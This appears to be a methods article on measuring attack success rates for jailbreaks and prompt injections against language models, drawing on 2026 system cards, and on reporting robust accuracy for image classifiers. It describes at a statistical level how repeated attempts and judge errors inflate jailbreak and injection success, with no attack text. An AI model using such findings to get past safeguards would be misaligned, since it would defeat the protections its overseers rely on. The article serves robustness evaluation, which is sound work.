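An evaluator who attacks an image classifier knows in advance which changes the budget allows and which label is correct. Neither is settled for a model that produces text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount as they could a pixel value. There is also no agreed norm for measuring a change. Counting changed words doesn't capture changes in meaning, because replacing one word can reverse a request and rewriting every word can preserve it. Evaluators therefore specify what the attacker can see, where the attacker's text reaches the model and how many attempts the attacker gets, and they rarely limit how far an attack may move from an original text.

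Success is also harder to recognise. Most tests use either jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with a request it should refuse, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. A judge, often another language model, decides whether each attempt succeeded, sometimes wrongly. Attacks on image classifiers can only overestimate robust accuracy, but a judge that mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones can also make a language model look less robust than it is.

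### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of attack success rates often do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make and the conditions of the attack. A comparison is sound only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its probability accurately. In practice, researchers need to define the same target quantity for both rates, sample requests from the same population, count repeated attempts by the same rule and use a judge that is valid for both.

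Confidence intervals don't correct for a mismatch in what two attack success rates measure, because they cover only chance variation. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake of comparing such rates to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG, on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. They collected one response to each request for GCG, but 392 for Generation Exploitation, from which a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. If a model has only a 1% chance of complying each time, 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which method is stronger. A fairer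 test would also give GCG 392 chances per request.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack that succeeds on 2% of attempts fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. It therefore succeeds on about 87% of targets within 100 attempts. An evaluator could truthfully report either 2% or 87% as the attack's success rate.

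Real attempts are rarely independent. Some targets are much harder than others, so failures are concentrated on the same ones. Attempts also resemble one another, so if one version of an attack fails, a slight variation will probably fail too. Both effects lower the share of targets broken. Suppose the 2% average came entirely from 4% of the targets, on each of which half the attempts succeeded. A hundred attempts per target would then break only 4% of all targets. However, an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are stronger than the first.

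The table compares the formula with published results for prompt injections. Most of these results come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that its developer, Anthropic, published with the model in July 2026. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The security company Gray Swan supplied the benchmark or the attacker in each case.

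| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Targets broken if independent | Targets broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, fixed attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, fixed attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, fixed attacks | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |

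The formula overestimates every result, and the error is largest in the computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have had at least one successful attempt.

Conversely, an attack can break more targets without succeeding more often per attempt. Huang and colleagues had claimed that some settings for generating text make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The share of responses that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

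This happens because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. Some requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, while others became less likely to succeed. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, 20% succeed at least once, even with 49 attempts at each. Nearly all 100 would succeed at least once in 49 attempts if each request succeeded a fifth of the time.

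Repeated attempts can also account for much of a jailbreak's measured success. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 attempts per request but tried the unaltered request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the unaltered requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88%, plus or minus four points, and many of the others were below 60%.

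The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, and attack success rates on them don't indicate the rates on current models. Still, a claim that a new jailbreak works because it succeeded within 50 attempts needs evidence that the success rate within 50 attempts is higher with the jailbreak than without it.

### Requests that aren't harmful

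The 31% rate for unaltered requests could mean that the model was unsafe before any attack, or that some of the requests were acceptable. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 test requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but several in the adult-content category concern ordinary matters such as dating apps. The test counts an answer to one of these as a successful attack, even though the model is right to answer.

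Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as evidence that attacks worked despite OpenAI's ban. Those rates may correctly reflect how often the models answered, but they are a poor measure of how often the answers violated the policy.

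### Judge error

Even with suitable requests, a judge can make equally robust models look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures follow if, in 100 responses from the first model, the judge counts 38 of the 50 real successes and 8 false ones (a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%), while for the second it counts 45 real successes and 15 false ones (90% and 30%).

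If experts check a sample of each model's responses, an evaluator can estimate both error rates and work backwards:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models. A single accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough for the correction, and neither are error rates measured on another model.

Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives much more damaging. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its responses as successful attacks. If those errors are independent, the judge will mark at least one success on about 63% of targets within 100 attempts.

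The accuracy of judges varies between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare on other models. In the same study, a judge based on fixed rules recorded success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language-model judge recorded 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, which reversed the order of the two models.

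Some jailbreaks make the model produce nonsense, which a judge may count as compliance, so a method that produces more nonsense can appear to succeed more often. A judge's accuracy also depends on a clear definition of harm, which jailbreak studies seldom give.

Prompt-injection tests can avoid part of this problem, because the attacker usually wants the model to take a specific action. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, a program checks whether the injection succeeded.

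### Success by number of attempts in 2026 system cards

Developers differ in how much they publish about repeated attack attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of four companies in spring 2026. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta published results on 97 tasks without breaking them down by number of attempts.

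Reporting success rates by number of attempts matters most when they rise steeply. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a single attack attempt had a 17.8% chance of success when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance of success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A single figure for the model would have hidden both the effect of repeated attempts and the difference between settings.

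Anthropic's July card gives two rates for each of its tests with adaptive or professional attackers: the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. One can fall while the other rises. In the coding test, Anthropic added a safeguard that looks for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. For Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Someone who saw only one rate could easily have concluded that the safeguard helped or that it harmed this model, but the change is small enough to be chance, so these results don't show either.

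### Whether different tests rank models alike

The same card allows a limited comparison of rankings. The table's benchmark column shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, using attacks collected in a public competition. The other columns show the share of attempts that succeeded, followed in brackets by the number of scenarios broken. All the models could reason at length before acting, and none had extra safeguards.

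| Model | Benchmark of fixed attacks | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13/40) | 0.54% (1/14) | 3.70% (11/129) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8/40) | 0.82% (4/14) | 29.7% (71/129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23/40) | 7.14% (7/14) | 31.5% (81/129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7/40) | 2.25% (4/14) | 0.93% (9/129) |

Sonnet 5 is the least robust of the four models on the benchmark but the most robust in coding and browser use. The rank correlation between the benchmark and the coding test is −0.4, although four models are far too few to establish a general pattern. Opus 5 is more robust than Opus 4.8 in every column, so large differences between models can hold across tests even when the full ranking changes. The attacks and the tasks both differ between columns, so the table can't show which of them changes the ranking.

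How developers collect attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting benchmark results for those models. The browser attacks in the card were also developed against one model, Claude Opus 4.7, before Anthropic applied them to newer ones. A newer model might resist these attacks simply because it differs from Opus 4.7, as can happen with transfer attacks on image classifiers.

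Fixed attacks can also miss weaknesses that all the models share. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that stronger, adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

A model's measured attack success rate can change when a benchmark is updated under the same name. Between July and September, Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5.1's rate on the larger version was 1.0%, which is about a fifth of Opus 5's rate on that version but half of its rate on the July version.

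Another change in the September tests was that the older Opus 4.8 could answer in the tested model's place when a safety classifier blocked a request. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's benchmark runs, including about half of its coding runs. The substitutions made almost no difference to the attack success rate on the benchmark, which was 0.06% for runs that Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% for the others.

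They may have mattered more in the separate coding test with an adaptive attacker. Opus 5's attack success rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, and the attacker broke 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 13, while Sonnet 5's results barely moved. Opus 4.8 was the weakest of the four models in the July coding test, so its answers are a plausible cause of the rise. Fable 5.1, the most robust Claude model on the benchmark, had a 9.26% attack success rate in this coding test, and the attacker broke 31 scenarios.

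Anthropic also reported that Gray Swan's earlier tests had mistakenly let Claude 5 models reason in runs labelled "without thinking". The July coding results for Opus 5 therefore include two sets of runs with reasoning, in which attacks succeeded in 13 and 8 scenarios. The reasoning settings may have differed, but the gap suggests that a difference of a few scenarios is too small to rank models reliably.

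A model can also improve against one kind of attacker and do poorly against another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. But when users made malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests, it refused less often than any other model in the comparison. A prompt-injection ranking therefore can't replace a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests from its users.

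## What to report besides one number

Developers of language models sometimes publish a separate attack success rate for each kind of attacker. Papers on image classifiers more often give one figure, typically accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*). Good arguments support giving a single figure, but each leaves out something that a fuller report could supply.

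### The case for a single figure

An attacker chooses the attack, so resisting only the weaker ones doesn't help a defender. Carlini and colleagues write in their benchmark of attacking agents that only robustness against the strongest attack matters for security, whatever method the attacker uses. An average over attacks can therefore badly mislead. The network from Pang and colleagues averaged 31% accuracy across AutoAttack's four component attacks, but for every image, at least one of the four fooled it.

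The joint figure for all the attacks is also the tightest upper bound they provide. Anyone who quotes a higher figure ignores adversarial examples already found.

Readers also need a way to rank defences. In 2020 Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks overestimate it. The natural choice for sorting a leaderboard is the lowest known accuracy under attack.

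These reasons support publishing the joint figure, but not on its own. The strongest attack in an evaluation may be much weaker than the strongest possible one, and Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. When they score an attacking agent on many defences, they recommend plotting the accuracy that remains on each defence, and reporting a single number only if it is "absolutely necessary".

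### Accuracy at several budgets

Accuracy at a single attack budget can make very different models look alike. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two versions of the same small network on pictures of clothing, one against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 and the other against changes of up to 0.2. Under PGD at a budget of 0.1, the first version had 72.98% accuracy and the second had 75.26%. At a budget of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

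The remedy is to report accuracy at several budgets, in a curve or table. Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack at four budgets to test SIP-AT, a form of adversarial training that leaves the most informative pixels of each training image unchanged. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a large network, averaged over five training runs.

| Budget | Ordinary adversarial training | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|
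| 0 (clean) | 83.85 | 86.07 |
| 1/255 | 80.07 | 81.26 |
| 2/255 | 75.96 | 75.73 |
| 4/255 | 66.31 | 63.04 |
| 8/255 | 45.52 | 36.50 |

Results at 8/255 alone make SIP-AT look nine points worse. It is slightly better at 1/255, and whether that matters depends on the use. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to spot altered bird photographs. The participants almost always missed changes of 1/255 but noticed more than 80% of changes of 8/255, so Redgrave and Czajka consider small budgets more dangerous. That argument applies only where a person looks at the images. The participants also knew what to look for and had seen examples, so an unsuspecting person would probably notice less.

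With a fixed-budget attack, the curve requires a separate run at each budget. Evaluators can save some of this work by counting each success at a smaller budget as a success at larger ones, since a change that fits within 2/255 also fits within 4/255. This also keeps measured robust accuracy from rising with the budget, which true robust accuracy can't do. On one undefended bird classifier, Redgrave and Czajka report 0.00% accuracy at 2/255 and 0.01% at 4/255, so AutoAttack must have failed at 4/255 on a few images that it had attacked successfully at 2/255.

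Some papers reduce the curve to the area under it, which brings back some of the problems of reporting one number. Cinà and colleagues note that the area depends on clean accuracy, so comparing it between models with different clean accuracy is unfair. A curve also covers only one norm, and each further norm needs its own attacks.

### Errors before and after the attack

Both successful attacks and the model's ordinary mistakes lower robust accuracy. To separate the two, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, which gives the share of images the model classifies correctly that stay correct under attack.

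This ratio can mislead in the other direction. On the bird photographs, one of Redgrave and Czajka's networks with ordinary adversarial training fell from 37.44% clean accuracy to 30.76% at 1/255, and the corresponding SIP-AT network fell from 63.32% to 50.11%. The first kept 82% of its correct answers and the second 79%, so the ratio is higher for the network that is right far less often, with or without an attack. Reporting clean accuracy beside accuracy under attack avoids both problems and takes one forward pass per image.

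### Accuracy against steps or queries

Dong and colleagues recommend a second curve, with the number of attack steps or queries on the horizontal axis. In their example, two defences both end at zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100, and they call the second more resistant. But a white-box attacker can run 90 more steps with little extra computation, so the curve is more useful for query attacks. An operator who blocks users after 1,000 queries can read off the accuracy at that point. The equivalent for language models is the attack success rate by number of attempts.

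The curve also helps readers judge whether the attack ran long enough. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, a longer run would lower the estimate. If the curve has levelled off, that attack has stopped finding new adversarial examples, but another attack could still find more. Atzmon and colleagues' network would have produced a nearly flat curve far above its robust accuracy, because almost all its cross-entropy gradients were zero.

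*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* lists automatic convergence checks among the reasons for AutoAttack's popularity. But the checks in Auto-PGD determine when to shorten the steps, and don't show whether a longer run would fool more images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* justifies its shortened attack by saying that vulnerable images usually fail early. A plot for a few hundred images would have let readers check this.

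For plain PGD, the curve takes almost no extra compute, since the evaluator only has to record the predicted label after each step. Auto-PGD sets its checkpoints according to the planned length of the run, so the accuracy at step 40 of a 100-step run isn't the same as the accuracy after a 40-step run. An exact curve for Auto-PGD therefore needs a separate run for each point.

### Results for each attack and each attacker

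Readers can't tell from the joint figure which attack produced it. Redgrave and Czajka argue that masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated their results, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. They publish only the joint accuracies, so readers can't check on how many images Square Attack alone succeeded.

A better table gives accuracy under each attack and under all of them combined. Producing it takes more computation than a standard AutoAttack run, which skips an image once any attack has succeeded on it. The difference is largest for weak models, because a standard run would skip most of their images after the first attack. Publishing whether each attack succeeded on each image takes little space and lets others include a new attack in the combined accuracy later.

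Evaluators can also group the results by what the attacker can do. PubDef, for example, needs one figure for transfer attacks and another for white-box attacks. This requires a separate evaluation for each kind of attacker, with a stated query limit and list of surrogates, and someone may quote the higher figure without its conditions.

When a verifier has proved some images robust, the report can give a range from the certified accuracy to the best attack estimate. Even a wide range shows how much of the claim depends on the attacks.

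### Sampling error

The range between a proof and an attack concerns the images in the test set. A confidence interval reflects a separate uncertainty about how well those images represent others of the same kind. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. For an accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.55 percentage points and the margin is 3.0, so the interval runs from 57% to 63%. With 10,000 images, the margin is about one point.

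Bootstrapping gives a similar interval without a formula. The evaluator repeatedly draws a new test set from the original images, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) did this 2,000 times for a detector of AI-generated images. The detector's accuracy fell from 99.2% (interval 98.3% to 100%) before the attack to 82.0% (interval 78.3% to 85.8%) afterwards. Chance in the choice of images can't explain a drop that large.

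Smaller differences need a paired comparison. Suppose model A has 60% accuracy under attack and model B 58%, each on its own 1,000 images. The margin on the two-point difference is 4.3 points, so the result says little about which is better. Now suppose both models face the same n images, with b images on which only A stays correct and c on which only B does. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

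√[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

With b = 50 and c = 30, the standard error is 0.89 points and the margin is 1.7, so A's lead is probably real. The margin is smaller because images that are hard for both models, or easy for both, cancel out. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, b and c would be around 250 and 230, and the margin would return to 4.3 points.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images because AutoAttack took so long to run against it. To check the sample, they also used it to test models whose accuracy was already known. Two ImageNet networks with 29.22% and 26.24% accuracy on RobustBench scored 31.06% and 26.95% on the sample. The networks kept their order, and both differences are within the margin of error of about four points.

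A representative sample can't correct for a weak attack. DiffPure's original CIFAR-10 figure has a sampling interval of roughly 67% to 75%, and Lee and Kim's stronger attack later gave a result far below that range. The interval calculation treats each pass or fail as correct, so if the attack misses an adversarial example, the image counts as robust in every bootstrap sample that includes it. Testing more images only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

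### When every model scores near zero

Strong attacks at standard budgets can't rank undefended models. Redgrave and Czajka's two undefended CIFAR-10 networks had 39.15% and 37.51% accuracy at 1/255, but both had 0.00% at 8/255. This is a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that real differences disappear. On the bird photographs, which are larger, even 1/255 reduced two undefended networks to 0.15% and 0.05% accuracy.

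When a strong attack reduces every model's accuracy to near zero, a weaker attack can still separate the models. Hesse and colleagues compared 326 ImageNet models, most of them without adversarial training, using the geometric mean of accuracy under FGSM and PGD, divided by clean accuracy. They report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack. In general, though, if a strong attack would fool two models on every image, a difference between them under a weak attack measures only how often the weak attack fails.

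A smaller budget is the better choice because the evaluator can keep the strong attack, and the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy at that budget. Evaluators can also report the median size of the smallest change that fools the model, which can differ between models even when their accuracy is 0%. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the basic iterative method reduced both the undefended CIFAR-10 network and DeepDefense to 0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), but the median change it needed was 0.002 for the undefended network and 0.001 for DeepDefense.

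### Scores that need no attack

Some researchers try to avoid the cost and the errors of attacks by scoring a model on unaltered images. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, look at the feature vectors that a network computes just before its decision. They group the images by predicted class and find the centre of each group. With D as the average distance of the class centres from their common centre, and d as the average distance of images from their own class centre, the score is

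RDI = (D − d) / max(D, d)

If D is 8 and d is 2, the score is 0.75. A high score means the classes are compact and well separated, which Song and colleagues expect to make it harder for an attacker to move an input from one class to another. Calculating the score took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD evaluation.

In the RDI paper's tests on five image datasets, RDI ranked six or seven networks in the same order as average accuracy under four attacks, and nearly all adversarially trained networks scored higher than their undefended counterparts. But the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10 they used ten PGD steps of 0.0025 with a budget of 0.1, so a pixel could move at most a quarter of the budget from its starting point. Undefended networks normally have almost no robust accuracy at that budget, so the ranking mostly reflects how well they resist a weak attack.

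Talluri, whose testing tool uses RDI to screen models, reports better evidence from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. RDI's ranking agreed with AutoAttack's with a Kendall coefficient of at least 0.81, so about nine in ten pairs of models were in the same order in both. RDI is still limited because it depends only on the features of unaltered images. Two networks with the same features on those images would get the same score even if a tiny change fooled one and not the other.

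GREAT Score, from Li and colleagues, uses the model's confidence on images from a generative model. For each image it takes

√(π/2) · max(p_c − p_w, 0)

where p_c is the score of the correct class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p_w is the highest score of any wrong class. The average over images is the model's GREAT Score. If p_c is 0.8 and p_w is 0.1, the image scores 0.88. Li and colleagues present the average as a guaranteed lower bound on the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the model.

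That guarantee can't hold for classifiers in general. When a softmax turns logits into probabilities, multiplying the logits by a large number pushes p_c towards 1 on every correctly classified image, and the image's score towards 1.25. The predicted labels stay the same, so the smallest perturbation that fools the model also stays the same, and it may be far below 1.25.

GREAT Score has mixed results as a way of ranking models. Its rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66 on 17 defended CIFAR-10 models, and the model with the second-highest score was 13th on the leaderboard. Li and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.90 by adjusting how the model's scores are scaled, but they chose the adjustment to match the results of a Carlini-Wagner attack, so the score was no longer independent of attacks. Its correlation with AutoAttack on the same generated images was 0.37 before the adjustment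 and 0.69 after. All the models tested had some robustness, so these results don't show whether the score would detect a defence that has none.

GREAT Score ran 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack. At that speed, a developer could use it or RDI to choose which of many similar models to attack first. Neither score gives a bound that could replace the attack.

### Measures taken along the attack's path

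An attack's intermediate steps are also informative. Durgule recorded all 20 PGD steps on 3,000 correctly labelled images per model, and measured the loss, how closely each gradient's direction matched the previous one's, and the step at which the label first changed.

Under attacks at a budget of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, as we would expect, since their robust accuracies at that budget differed by only 2.3 points. Durgule concludes that the loss is a poor guide to robustness, but bases this on comparing those losses with robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2, where the networks differed by 60 points.

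The evidence against gradient alignment is stronger. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2 (1 means the same direction). The two networks had almost equal accuracy at that budget, so such a large difference shows that smooth, consistent gradients aren't a measure of robustness. They may still help to diagnose a failing attack.

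The number of steps to failure separated the models best, but this is partly true by definition, because the share of images that never fail is already an estimate of robustness. The distribution of first failures also contains nearly the same information as a plot of accuracy against steps. These results come from one small network design and one dataset.

### One model reported twice

Dong and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 48.3% at a budget of 8/255. The table gives a fuller report from the same experiments.

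| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test | 10,000 images, any wrong label counts, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 87.3% |
| White-box attacks | basic iterative method 48.3%, with momentum 50.9%, FGSM 56.0%, DeepFool 56.5% |
| Score-based attacks, up to 20,000 queries | NATTACK 48.6%, SPSA 61.1%, NES 65.5% |
| Transfer attacks from a TRADES network | 70.0% to 71.3% |
| Label-only attacks | no ℓ∞ result |
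| All attacks together | unpublished, at most 48.3% |
| Proven lower bound | none |
| Sampling margin on the lowest figure | ±1.0 point |
| Median smallest change found | 0.030 by the basic iterative method and by NATTACK, 0.055 to 0.067 by transfer |

The network gets 51.7% of images wrong under the best attack, including the 12.7% it gets wrong without one. Keeping the weights secret would protect it very little if the service returned scores and allowed 20,000 queries, because NATTACK did almost as well as the best white-box attack. The network's accuracy is near 70% only against an attacker who can't query it and has a surrogate no better than the TRADES network.

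The 48.3% figure is probably a few points too high, as the same attack's figure for the TRADES network probably was. A more accurate headline would therefore be "at most 48.3%, from seven direct attacks and four transfer attacks". Anyone who still has the results for each image could compute the joint figure without running another attack.
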